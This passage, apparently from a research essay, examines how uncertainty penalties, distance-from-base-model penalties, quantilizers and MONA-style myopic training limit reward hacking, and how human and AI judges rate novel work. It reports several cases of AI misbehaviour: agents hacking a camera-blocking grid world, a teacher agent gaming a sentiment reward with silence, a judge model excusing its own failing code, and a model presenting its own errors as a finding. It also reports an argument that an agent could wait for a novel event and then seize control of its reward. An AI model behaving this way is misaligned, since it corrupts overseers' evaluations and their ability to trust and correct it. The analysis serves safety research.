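Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse this limit for a program that learns from a fixed record of choices and rewards. The program scores each action by its average reward minus a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears in the record. When the weight on the penalty is near zero, the program picks the action with the best average reward. As the weight grows without limit, it picks the most common action, which they call imitation in this setting.

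Imitation can be the better rule if the demonstrators are good. If the best action makes up two thirds of the record and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from choosing the most common action is below 0.003 after 100 cases. That loss falls exponentially with the number of cases, while the guaranteed bound on the moderate penalty's loss falls only with the square root of that number. But if the best action makes up less than half the record, choosing the most common one can fail completely, while the moderate penalty still works. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when there is only one kind of situation, no single penalty setting is best for both good and bad demonstrators. With two or more kinds, one setting comes close to the best possible rate for both.

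### Untried actions stay untried

A moderate penalty can still keep an agent from discovering anything. At *k* = 1 the index scores 0.55. A new kind of action with a mean of 0.65 beats it only if

$$0.65 - \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} > 0.55$$

where *n* is the number of comparable cases, so *n* must be more than 25. But the penalty makes the agent avoid the action from the start, so it never reaches the second case, let alone the twenty-sixth. Better actions need fewer cases, but even an excellent one needs some:

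| Mean forecast for the new action | Cases needed to beat the index at *k* = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 101 |
| 0.65 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 3 |

An action with no cases scores lowest. Rashidinejad and colleagues' rule gives it an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its score is below the worst reward any action can earn.

Early in training, agents still try unlikely actions at random. This helps only if someone carries out the action and records the result, and each low score makes the agent less likely to try that action again. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can learn from a mentor who tries new things, but an agent whose mentor never does so has the same problem.

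The overseer's uncertainty about an action depends heavily on which past cases it treats as comparable. If it counts only identical rewrites of the code, it has no evidence about any new rewrite. If it counts all changes to the code, it has thousands of cases and will be far too confident about an unusual change.

#### Ways out of the trap

Data from elsewhere can supply the missing cases. For example, another team may already have run 26 rewrites of this kind and checked the rows afterwards. The overseer could use those records to approve the next rewrite without anyone taking a new risk.

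Without such data, the team can run trials on a copy of the database, outside the normal scoring. Xu and colleagues trained a pessimistic reward model on fixed preference data. They point out that collecting new preferences during training costs more but lets the agent cover good behaviour that the old data missed.

Another option is to penalise only uncertain harm. Suppose a rewrite has a 0.8 probability of working, in which case it is worth 0.9. If it fails, it stops with an error and the old version runs instead, which is worth 0. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so at *k* = 1 the ordinary penalty lowers the rewrite's score to 0.36, below the index's. A penalty that counts only outcomes below zero leaves the score at 0.72, above the index's, because the rewrite has no such outcomes.

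The original rewrite still gets a deduction because it can lose data. Its expected shortfall below zero is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, and it scores higher than the index if the weight on that shortfall is below about 0.7. Such a penalty is safe only if the overseer has thought of the possible harms. It suits actions that somebody can undo, and is riskier for a change whose side effects nobody has listed.

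### Judging is often easier than inventing

The trap assumes that the overseer learns about actions only by counting past cases, but an overseer can also work out what an action will do. Suppose the nightly task adds up every order a shop has ever received, and the agent proposes to keep a running total and add each order as it arrives. An overseer that never thought of this may see at once why it works, and forecast a value of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At *k* = 1 that gives a score of 0.75, well above the index. The penalty hasn't made the agent an imitator here, because the overseer has never taken this action or seen anyone take it.

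An unfamiliar action can also have familiar consequences. Suppose the agent wants to sort rows in a strange order inside a scratch table that the system erases every morning. The overseer doesn't need to understand the order to know that, at worst, the sort will slow the system down overnight.

A series of predictable steps can lead to a situation nobody has seen before. Two chess players who understand each of their moves often reach a position that has never occurred, and 200 routine changes can produce a database unlike any the overseer has seen. Penalising uncertainty at each step doesn't prevent this if each step is predictable when the agent takes it. The agent can therefore do more than imitate, but this is less safe than imitation might seem, because the overseer may forecast poorly in the new situation. If the overseer notices that its forecasts have become worse, the penalty grows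 and the agent slows down.

Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it. A thousand lines of tangled code can be quick to write and very slow to check. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, one participant noted that when good ideas are harder to evaluate than to generate, an agent that proposes ideas to a weaker judge adds nothing. In that case, penalising uncertainty would give high scores mostly to familiar work.

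Another participant asked whether a MONA agent might just end up choosing the actions the overseer would have picked. It also seemed possible that the agent would choose useless actions that impress the overseer, or useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of. The participant suggested comparing the agent with an overseer that chooses the actions itself.

One of the paper's authors replied that the agents' true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks. A frozen copy of the agent would perform only as well as the agent did before training. If the agent and overseer are the same model, the rise therefore means that the agent did better than the overseer would have.

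This is weak evidence for the general point. The author acknowledged that the overseer was stronger than the agent in the test-writing task, because the team had prompted the agent to program badly. The feedback also included facts from outside the overseer, such as whether the code passed its tests and whether the loan decision was right. Some of the improvement may have come from those facts rather than from the overseer recognising good ideas. The experiments did not include the comparison the participant suggested or any penalty on uncertainty.

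### Pessimism with and without imitation

Some methods make the link to imitation explicit. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from an adversary that picks a reward model. The adversary wants the model to fit people's recorded preferences but also to give the agent's answers low scores, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against it. Under mild conditions, this contest is equivalent to training the agent on the sum of two terms:

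$$\text{loss} = \text{preference loss} + \text{imitation loss}$$

The preference term trains the agent to favour the responses people chose, while the imitation term trains it to reproduce responses that the data cover well, such as the chosen ones.

Liu and colleagues give a small example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which someone preferred *a* to *b*. An agent trained on the preference term alone can stop producing *b* and still answer *c* half the time, because the data contain nothing about *c*. With the imitation term, the agent always answers *a*. The starting model produced *a* and *b* equally often, so the trained agent is not a copy of it. The agent imitates selectively, and the imitation term favours only responses already in the data.

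Whether penalising uncertainty leads to imitation depends partly on how a method measures uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats it as the distance between an answer's internal features and the average features of answers from a model trained on examples. Two answers at the same distance get the same penalty, even if the overseer could easily see that one is excellent. A large penalty of this kind pushes the agent back towards the example-trained model.

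The pessimistic reward model from Xu and colleagues is evidence that penalising uncertainty need not turn training into imitation. Their summarising agent moved much further from its starting model than usual, yet the judge still preferred its summaries to human ones 40.8% of the time. Adding a penalty for distance from the starting model lowered that share to 36.0%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the added penalty excluded good behaviour that the pessimistic scores allowed. The models were small and the task was ordinary summarising, but the result shows that an agent can avoid overrated answers without staying close to its original behaviour.

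### Penalising distance directly

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, also called the base model, keeps an agent near known behaviour more directly. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the agent's actions are under the agent than under the base model. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under this penalty is

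$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the base model and *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*. The agent keeps the base model's habits and tilts them towards higher rewards.

Suppose the agent chooses only between the index and the rewrite, with scores of 0.60 and 0.65. Its chance of choosing the rewrite depends on β and on how often the base model would choose it:

| Base model's chance of choosing the rewrite | Agent's chance with β = 0.1 | Agent's chance with β = 0.01 |
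|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β grows, a distance penalty makes the agent's behaviour approach the base model's, including how often it takes each action. In the limit this is true imitation, whereas an uncertainty penalty leads the agent to take the best-known action every time.

A designer can use both an uncertainty penalty and a distance penalty. Hahami and colleagues set their strengths equal for simplicity but note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. With an uncertainty penalty of *k* = 1 and a distance penalty of β = 0.1, the agent's chance of choosing the rewrite falls from the base model's 10% to 0.2%. If the overseer then reads the code and finds it sound, the uncertainty disappears, the score rises to 0.9, and the agent's chance of choosing the rewrite rises to about 79%. With a distance penalty alone, what the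 overseer learns affects the agent's choice only through the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues object that a policy's distance from the base model has no direct connection to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise the policy is. Choosing β is also hard when nobody can detect the reward hacking that the penalty should prevent.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the search in another way. It ranks a base model's possible actions by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 5% and 1,000 proposals, it picks one of the best 50. No action becomes more than 1/*q* = 20 times as likely as under the base model. If the base model would lose data once in 1,000 actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 50. By contrast, in the table above, a lead of only 0.05 multiplied the odds of the rewrite by 148 under a distance penalty with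 β = 0.01.

With *q* = 100%, the quantilizer is the base model. With a tiny *q*, it searches almost as hard as ordinary training and is nearly as likely to find overrated actions. Farquhar and colleagues think choosing a good *q* and a suitable base distribution would be difficult.

### A predictor is a weak anchor

These methods assume that staying close to the base model is safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the base model only predicts what trustworthy people would do.

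Suppose careful engineers never delete a certain log, but a model that predicts their behaviour gives deletion a 0.5% chance because it can't rule it out. An agent that deletes the log 0.5% of the time is at zero distance from the model but at infinite distance from the engineers, who never delete it. Staying close to the model therefore doesn't ensure that the agent stays close to the engineers.

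The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, and afterwards predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so a variant that takes 20 more bits to describe keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight, however much of that data the predictor receives.

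An agent can wait for the event and then behave as the variant predicts. The switch brings the total distance to about 20 bits, and the agent can then follow the new behaviour indefinitely with little further increase. If the reward is faulty, the highest-scoring behaviour may be a reward hack. Cohen and Hutter's proof about pessimistic agents uses a similar variant, but in that proof it keeps the agent cautious.

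More training data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the base model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The team capped the agent's distance from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, and 10 nats would let the agent always do something that the base model would do once in about 22,000 conversations.

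The agent, playing a teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to bring empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the agent's permitted distance from the base model. After those, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the total. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the teacher was silent at least as often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total distance rather than the average per word.

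Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that a predictor fails to rule out. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event and then seizing control of its reward, which Cohen and colleagues say the models were too weak to test.

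Changing the measure of distance can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the designer limits the total probability that the agent may move, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. Using the KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

#### A base model that asks for help

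They propose making the base model pessimistic about what the people would do. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 90% to the index and 10% to the rewrite, while another assigns 100% to the index. The base model then assigns 90% to the index and 0% to the rewrite, and the remaining 10% is the probability that it asks a person for help.

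If the hypotheses the model keeps include the true description of the people, the model gives no action more probability than they would. Limiting the agent's distance from this model is then at least as strict as setting the same limit on its distance from the people. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent can still choose among actions that people would take and favour the better ones, but it won't do what they never would. This design deliberately penalises uncertainty to keep the agent near imitation.

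An earlier result shows that the imitator's chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator in practice, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They expect it to allow performance moderately above the human level, but not the best a very capable agent could achieve. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues tested would not have met that condition, because all of them overrated the same flawed answers.

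## Do human and AI judges mark down unfamiliar work?

Overseers may already mark down unfamiliar actions without being told to. Deducting points for uncertainty would then add to that bias, though designers who do this usually assume the forecast is unbiased.

Suppose an unbiased overseer would value the unknown rewrite at 0.75, but the forecast is marked down to 0.65 because the code looks strange. With *k* = 0.2, the designer means to deduct 0.10 from the rewrite, but the markdown raises the total deduction to 0.20, as if *k* were 0.4. The rewrite would beat the index at any *k* below 0.33 without the markdown, but only below 0.11 with it.

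Researchers can fairly easily find out whether judges give novel work lower scores. Showing that those scores are too low is much harder, because novel work may really turn out worse on average. Researchers would need a separate measure of the work's value, which many studies lack.

### Grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, describe an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school, with 150 proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was rating it.

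A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science publications.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. This estimate adjusts for differences between evaluators and for each proposal's topic, length and author's record. It uses only 689 of the scores, because the team had the details it needed only for authors from the host university. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At the low end of the novelty range, scores rose with novelty.

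Evaluators were assigned at random, so novel proposals didn't systematically get stricter ones. But random assignment can't make two proposals equal in everything except novelty, and nobody measured how the projects turned out. Boudreau and colleagues think experts misjudge ideas that lie outside what they know, but they can't rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects. The experiment therefore shows that evaluators rated novel work lower, but not whether those ratings were too low. By an estimate that Boudreau and colleagues cite, researchers whose proposals are rejected drop the whole line of research between a third and a half of the time, and in those cases nobody finds out whether the scores were right.

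Evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. If they were wrong to mark the novel ones down, averaging more scores will not correct the error, and a penalty based on disagreement would not identify those proposals as uncertain.

Evaluators were also stricter when a proposal was close to their own field, with the closest evaluators scoring about one point lower than the most distant. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so this effect is causal. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. If an overseer escalates only unfamiliar actions to specialists, it may compare strict scores for those actions with lenient scores for routine ones. The specialist should probably score the routine alternative too.

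### Papers and later citations

Citations provide a second measure of a paper, years after it was first judged. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used the citation histories of 1,056,936 articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. They found that novel papers tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. Novel papers were also less likely to be among the most cited over a short period, and recognition came late. In an earlier version of the work, they also report that citations of novel papers varied more, and that papers building on highly novel research were more likely to be highly cited.

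This comes closer to showing that people underrated novel work, because early attention was a poor guide to later use. It is still not conclusive, since other researchers may have needed years to develop an idea before they could use it, in which case the early readers made no mistake. Researchers may also have chosen to submit their novel papers to less prominent journals. Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022), which draws on 700,000 publications, reports that journals took longer to process more novel papers, but a slow decision can reflect care as well as doubt.

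Teplitskiy and colleagues found a different result in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), which covers submissions to 49 journals. The journals accepted manuscripts in the most novel fifth 6.5 percentage points more often than those in the least novel fifth. Novel papers that also drew on conventional combinations of sources were accepted even more often. Reviewers in these fields evidently don't dislike novelty as such.

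One possible explanation is that reviewers are more willing to accept an unusual approach when they can see its results in a manuscript than when they have to predict them from a grant proposal. If so, the grant competition is the better model for an overseer that scores actions before their outcomes are known, and journal review is closer to one that waits for the outcome. But the studies also measured novelty differently and covered different fields, so this is a guess.

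### Raters prefer typical text

Many overseers are reward models trained on human ratings, so they would learn any bias in those ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that people who rate text systematically favour what is familiar, and that this is a main reason trained language models give such similar answers. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same joke each time.

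One study tested whether people favor typical writing, using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. It measured how typical each response was by the probability that an untuned language model gave to its words. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other response multiplied a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the model used to measure typicality.

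The result shows a preference for typical text that correctness doesn't explain, but part of that preference may be justified. A typical answer may be clearer or better organised than an equally correct but less typical one, and raters would be right to reward that.

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a preference does in training. Suppose the reward is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

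where π₀ is again the base model and α measures how much raters favour typical text. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the usual distance penalty, given in the previous section, yields

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

An agent keeps the base model's proportions among equally good responses when α = 0 and exaggerates them when α is positive. Suppose the base model adds an index 90% of the time and tries the rewrite 10% of the time, and both are equally good. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3, and the agent's chance of trying the rewrite falls to about 0.1%. A smaller β lowers that chance further, because the typicality preference then has more influence.

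Models seem to keep much of their variety after training, even though their usual responses don't show it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They suggest using the same method to help agents explore during training. This would give the overseer more unusual actions to score, but would not change how it scores them.

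A model's outputs can also be narrow for reasons that don't involve the raters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls produced the same option. The paper attributes this to a fault in how models sample after instruction tuning. Similar answers from a model are therefore weak evidence that its raters were biased, and the comparison of equally correct pairs is better evidence.

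Even a mild preference for the familiar can have large effects if a system applies it repeatedly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that learns from its own samples after a verifier has discarded those far from its reference data. In tests on a simple mixture of distributions, the rare group vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300 when new samples replaced the old ones each round. The group shrank but survived when the old samples stayed in the data. An overseer trained on actions that an earlier overseer approved could have the same problem, and keeping older records would help.

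### AI judges and predictable text

AI judges may favour familiar work more strongly than people do. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so predictable text has low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied eight models and found that they rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. They concluded that AI judges prefer their own writing because it is familiar to them.

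More recent tests suggest that familiarity explains only part of this. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which corresponds to 9–16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

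Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so they could tell when a judge was wrong. In one experiment, 12 models judged whether code met the requirements of particular unit tests. The team counted how often each judge marked code as passing a test it had failed, then divided the judge's error rate on its own code by its error rate on code from unrelated models.

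For most judges this ratio was above 1, and for GPT-5 it was 20. Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which could explain some of that. But when the team compared GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to excuse its own failures as the other model's.

Pombal and colleagues then checked whether predictability was responsible, using the nine judges whose weights are public. The ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs most predictable to each judge. Whether the judge recognised its own work made more difference. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to recognise. Across all 12 judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own programs and 5.32 for the longest, so the bias was strongest for the programs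 that were probably hardest to check.

Greater ability doesn't seem to reduce models' bias towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so.

But labels can also bias judges against AI work. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels that identified each text's author as a person or an AI. Both groups favoured text labelled as human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as the people's. The same text got different ratings under different labels, so the preference was clearly a bias and not a response to quality. An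 AI overseer might therefore mark an action down simply because it has been told that an AI proposed it.

How much these biases matter in training depends on which actions the overseer compares. If all the candidate actions come from the same agent, a bonus or deduction for authorship applies to all of them and cancels out, just as an equal uncertainty penalty does. A preference for predictable actions doesn't cancel out, because some candidates are more predictable than others. A bonus for self-recognition might not cancel out either, because when the agent and the overseer are copies of one model, an unusual action may look to the overseer like someone else's work and lose the bonus that the agent's usual actions get.

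### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Judges can also overrate novel work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) by randomly assigning 43 researchers ideas from either human experts or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had scored the model's ideas higher as proposals. When reviewers read the finished papers, without knowing where the ideas came from, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's ideas no longer scored higher.

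Unlike the grant experiment, this study scored the same ideas both before and after somebody tried them. However, it compared AI ideas with human ones rather than novel ideas with familiar ones. The model's proposals may have looked good because they were fluent and detailed, and the evidence on persuasion suggests that training can make an agent better at making proposals look good in this way.

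Current models often suggest good directions but fail in execution. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tried models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they could propose promising research but struggled to turn it into experiments someone could act on. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as a recently published one. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will still claim it can automate such research.

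Tests of AI judges don't necessarily reveal either error. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (2026) has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and compares their choices with those of human researchers. For 50 of the 92 pairs, another researcher had also scored both proposals, and agreed with the recorded preference 83% of the time. But nobody had carried out the projects to see which was better, so a model that shared all of the researchers' biases, for or against novelty, would get a perfect score.

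If the overseer overrates the rewrite by 0.10, the rewrite's real mean is 0.55. A penalty of *k* = 0.2 then corrects the forecast exactly, and the overseer rightly prefers the index. The same penalty can therefore double an existing markdown or cancel an exaggeration. Judges may well overrate novelty they can follow and underrate novelty they can't. The rise and fall of scores in the grant competition would fit that, although it doesn't prove it.

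### From texts to an agent's actions

Most of this evidence concerns finished texts or whole proposals. I expect some of the bias to carry over to scores for an agent's individual steps, but its size is unknown, and even its direction may vary.

Part of the difficulty is that typical wording doesn't always mean a typical action. A rewrite that drops rows can consist of ordinary-looking code, and an agent can describe a routine index in peculiar language. An overseer that favours predictable text would then score the dangerous action too high and the safe one too low. The tests by Pombal and colleagues come closest to the real task because the judges had to assess whether code would behave correctly. However, the tests measured favouritism towards an author, not towards familiar methods.

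A direct experiment would need tasks whose results a program can measure. The researchers would stop an agent at some step, collect perhaps 20 possible actions, and have the overseer score each one before anything ran. They would then continue from every action many times on copies of the environment, and record the average result. Finally, they would fit

$$\text{score}_i = a + b\,v_i + c\,n_i + \text{error}$$

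where *v* is an action's measured value and *n* is its unfamiliarity, such as its distance from the cases the overseer has seen. A negative *c* would mean that the overseer gives unfamiliar actions lower scores than equally good familiar ones, and a positive *c* would mean the reverse. The researchers would need many continuations per action. If *v* is noisy and unfamiliar actions are worse on average, *c* absorbs some of the real difference in quality and looks like bias.

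Researchers could also vary familiarity without changing the action's value. To test the effect of style, they could write the same change to the database in a common style and an odd one, and confirm that both versions return the same rows. Any difference in score would be a mistake. To test familiarity with the method, they could show some overseers, chosen at random, 20 earlier rewrites that succeeded exactly as often as the overseers had expected. Those examples should reduce the overseers' uncertainty but not change their mean forecast. If the mean rises, the overseers had been marking the rewrite down for being strange.

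A designer who had measured the markdown could add it back to the forecast before applying the penalty, and then choose *k* based only on the uncertainty.

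## How much capability does each policy cost, and when is it worth paying?

Even with an unbiased forecast, every policy gives up some good actions or lets some bad ones through. The resulting loss depends on how bad the bad actions are. In the database example so far, a rewrite that loses data has been worth −0.35. Suppose instead that the lost rows are customer payments that nobody can reconstruct, and losing them is worth −10.

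The table gives the true expected value, per night, of what the agent learns to do under each policy.

| Policy | Chance of running a sound rewrite | Chance of running a faulty one | Value if data loss is worth −0.35 | Value if data loss is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default pessimism: always add the index | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Abstention, then a perfect review | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 minus the cost of the review | 0.84 minus the cost of the review |
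| Justification, with informative explanations | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Justification, with faulty rewrites explained equally well | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.65 | −1.09 |
| Deferring to outcomes, with data loss hidden | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −1.28 |

Every value follows from one formula. If *S* is the chance of running a sound rewrite, *B* the chance of running a faulty one and *L* the value of losing data, then

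$$V = 0.60 + 0.30\,S - (0.60 - L)\,B$$

A sound rewrite gains 0.30 over the index. A faulty one loses 0.95 in the mild case, which cancels the gain from about three sound rewrites, and 10.60 in the severe case, which cancels the gain from about 35.

### What the ranking depends on

The table assumes that the agent learns exactly what each policy rewards and that four in five rewrites are sound, however long training lasts. It also assumes that the overseer accepts every rewrite with a convincing explanation, whatever the stakes. An overseer that knew data loss was worth −10 would value an explained rewrite at only about 0.06 and add the index instead.

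The size of the loss matters most. Without further information, the rewrite beats the index only if data loss is milder than −0.60. With informative explanations, that threshold becomes −3. The chance of a fault also matters, and more so as the loss grows. If data loss is worth −0.35, the rewrite is better if fewer than 24% of rewrites are faulty. At −10 the limit is 2.8%, and an overseer can hardly know a probability that precisely for a kind of action it has never seen.

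Abstention looks best mainly because the reviewer in the table never makes a mistake. In the severe case, abstaining does worse than always adding the index when the reviewer misses more than about 11% of faulty rewrites, even if the review uses no resources. If nobody reviews the action, the agent keeps its existing habits.

Default pessimism gives up 0.24 a night compared with a free and perfect review. An overseer that correctly forecasts a loss of −10 doesn't need a penalty for uncertainty, because its mean forecast for the rewrite is already −1.28. The penalty is useful when the overseer wrongly forecasts a loss of only −0.35. Its mean forecast for the rewrite is then 0.65, but any *k* above 0.11 still leads it to add the index instead. So pessimism protects against underestimating the harm, provided the overseer notices that it is unsure.

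### Noisy forecasts in Camera Dropbox

A foresight reward doesn't have to reduce capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent learns an optimal policy. Any loss of capability comes from errors in the forecasts or the training.

One experiment measured the effect of forecasting errors in Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The attempt ends after 50 moves, or as soon as the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can earn nearly twice as much as one that behaves as intended.

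The team simulated an overseer by computing the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. The overseer's approval was this policy's expected reward from each position, plus random noise. The team also varied the number of steps over which the agent learned from rewards, from one step (MONA) to the whole attempt (ordinary training).

Longer horizons led to more hacking, but the agent needed them to do the task well when forecasts were noisier. A wasted move lowers the value of the position by only 0.01 or 0.02, which even modest noise can hide. With a longer horizon, the agent can learn directly from the reward of 1 for a box. The team could identify the horizons that worked without hacking because they already knew what hack to look for.

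They also tried giving no approval at all. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent given very noisy approval (noise with a standard deviation of 0.9). This suggests that an overseer with almost no idea of an action's value does less harm by giving no score than by guessing, though the agent learns less. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between abstaining and guessing, but it is rough because the simulated overseer abstained on every action, not only on those it couldn't judge.

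A longer horizon does not always make an agent more capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. They still expect longer horizons to generally produce more powerful agents.

MONA is also unnecessary when ordinary training wouldn't find the hack. In another environment the team built, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in half of them. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored this, sometimes by encoding their limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The team thinks the training setup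 probably caused this.

None of these environments shows how much MONA reduces capability on ordinary work. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being hackable. The researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time.

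### Safe or merely incompetent?

No real overseer can calculate its forecasts exactly, which is why Heath tried learned ones. The first two rows of the table come from data that the original team released:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

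Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded attempts. One estimated the probability that an attempt would end as intended, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second. This is a form of reasoning from precedent, and it requires examples of the hack, though MONA itself does not.

The best run lasted 1,536 steps, about 1/650 the length of the original training. That is about 31 attempts if each used all 50 moves. The agent had barely begun to learn the task. Its average return, by the designer's true standard, was −0.36, compared with −0.50 for an agent that never pushed in a box.

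The hack takes more skill than the intended task, so an agent this weak might never hack, no matter how bad the approval signal is. Heath adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most of the results also come from single runs, and repeating a run with the same settings can give different results.

We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether learned approval makes an agent safe. With a million steps, the agent might learn the intended behaviour, or it might find positions that the classifiers overrate and start to hack. Ordinary training for 1,536 steps would be a useful control. If that agent doesn't hack either, the 0% for learned approval is little evidence that learned approval prevents hacking.

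### Recoverable mistakes

Short-sighted training costs least when the agent can easily recover from a bad step. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, define this precisely for programs that a model writes and then revises after seeing test results. The task is one-step recoverable if no single action can lower the best achievable total by more than a fixed amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

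$$-1 \le Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 0$$

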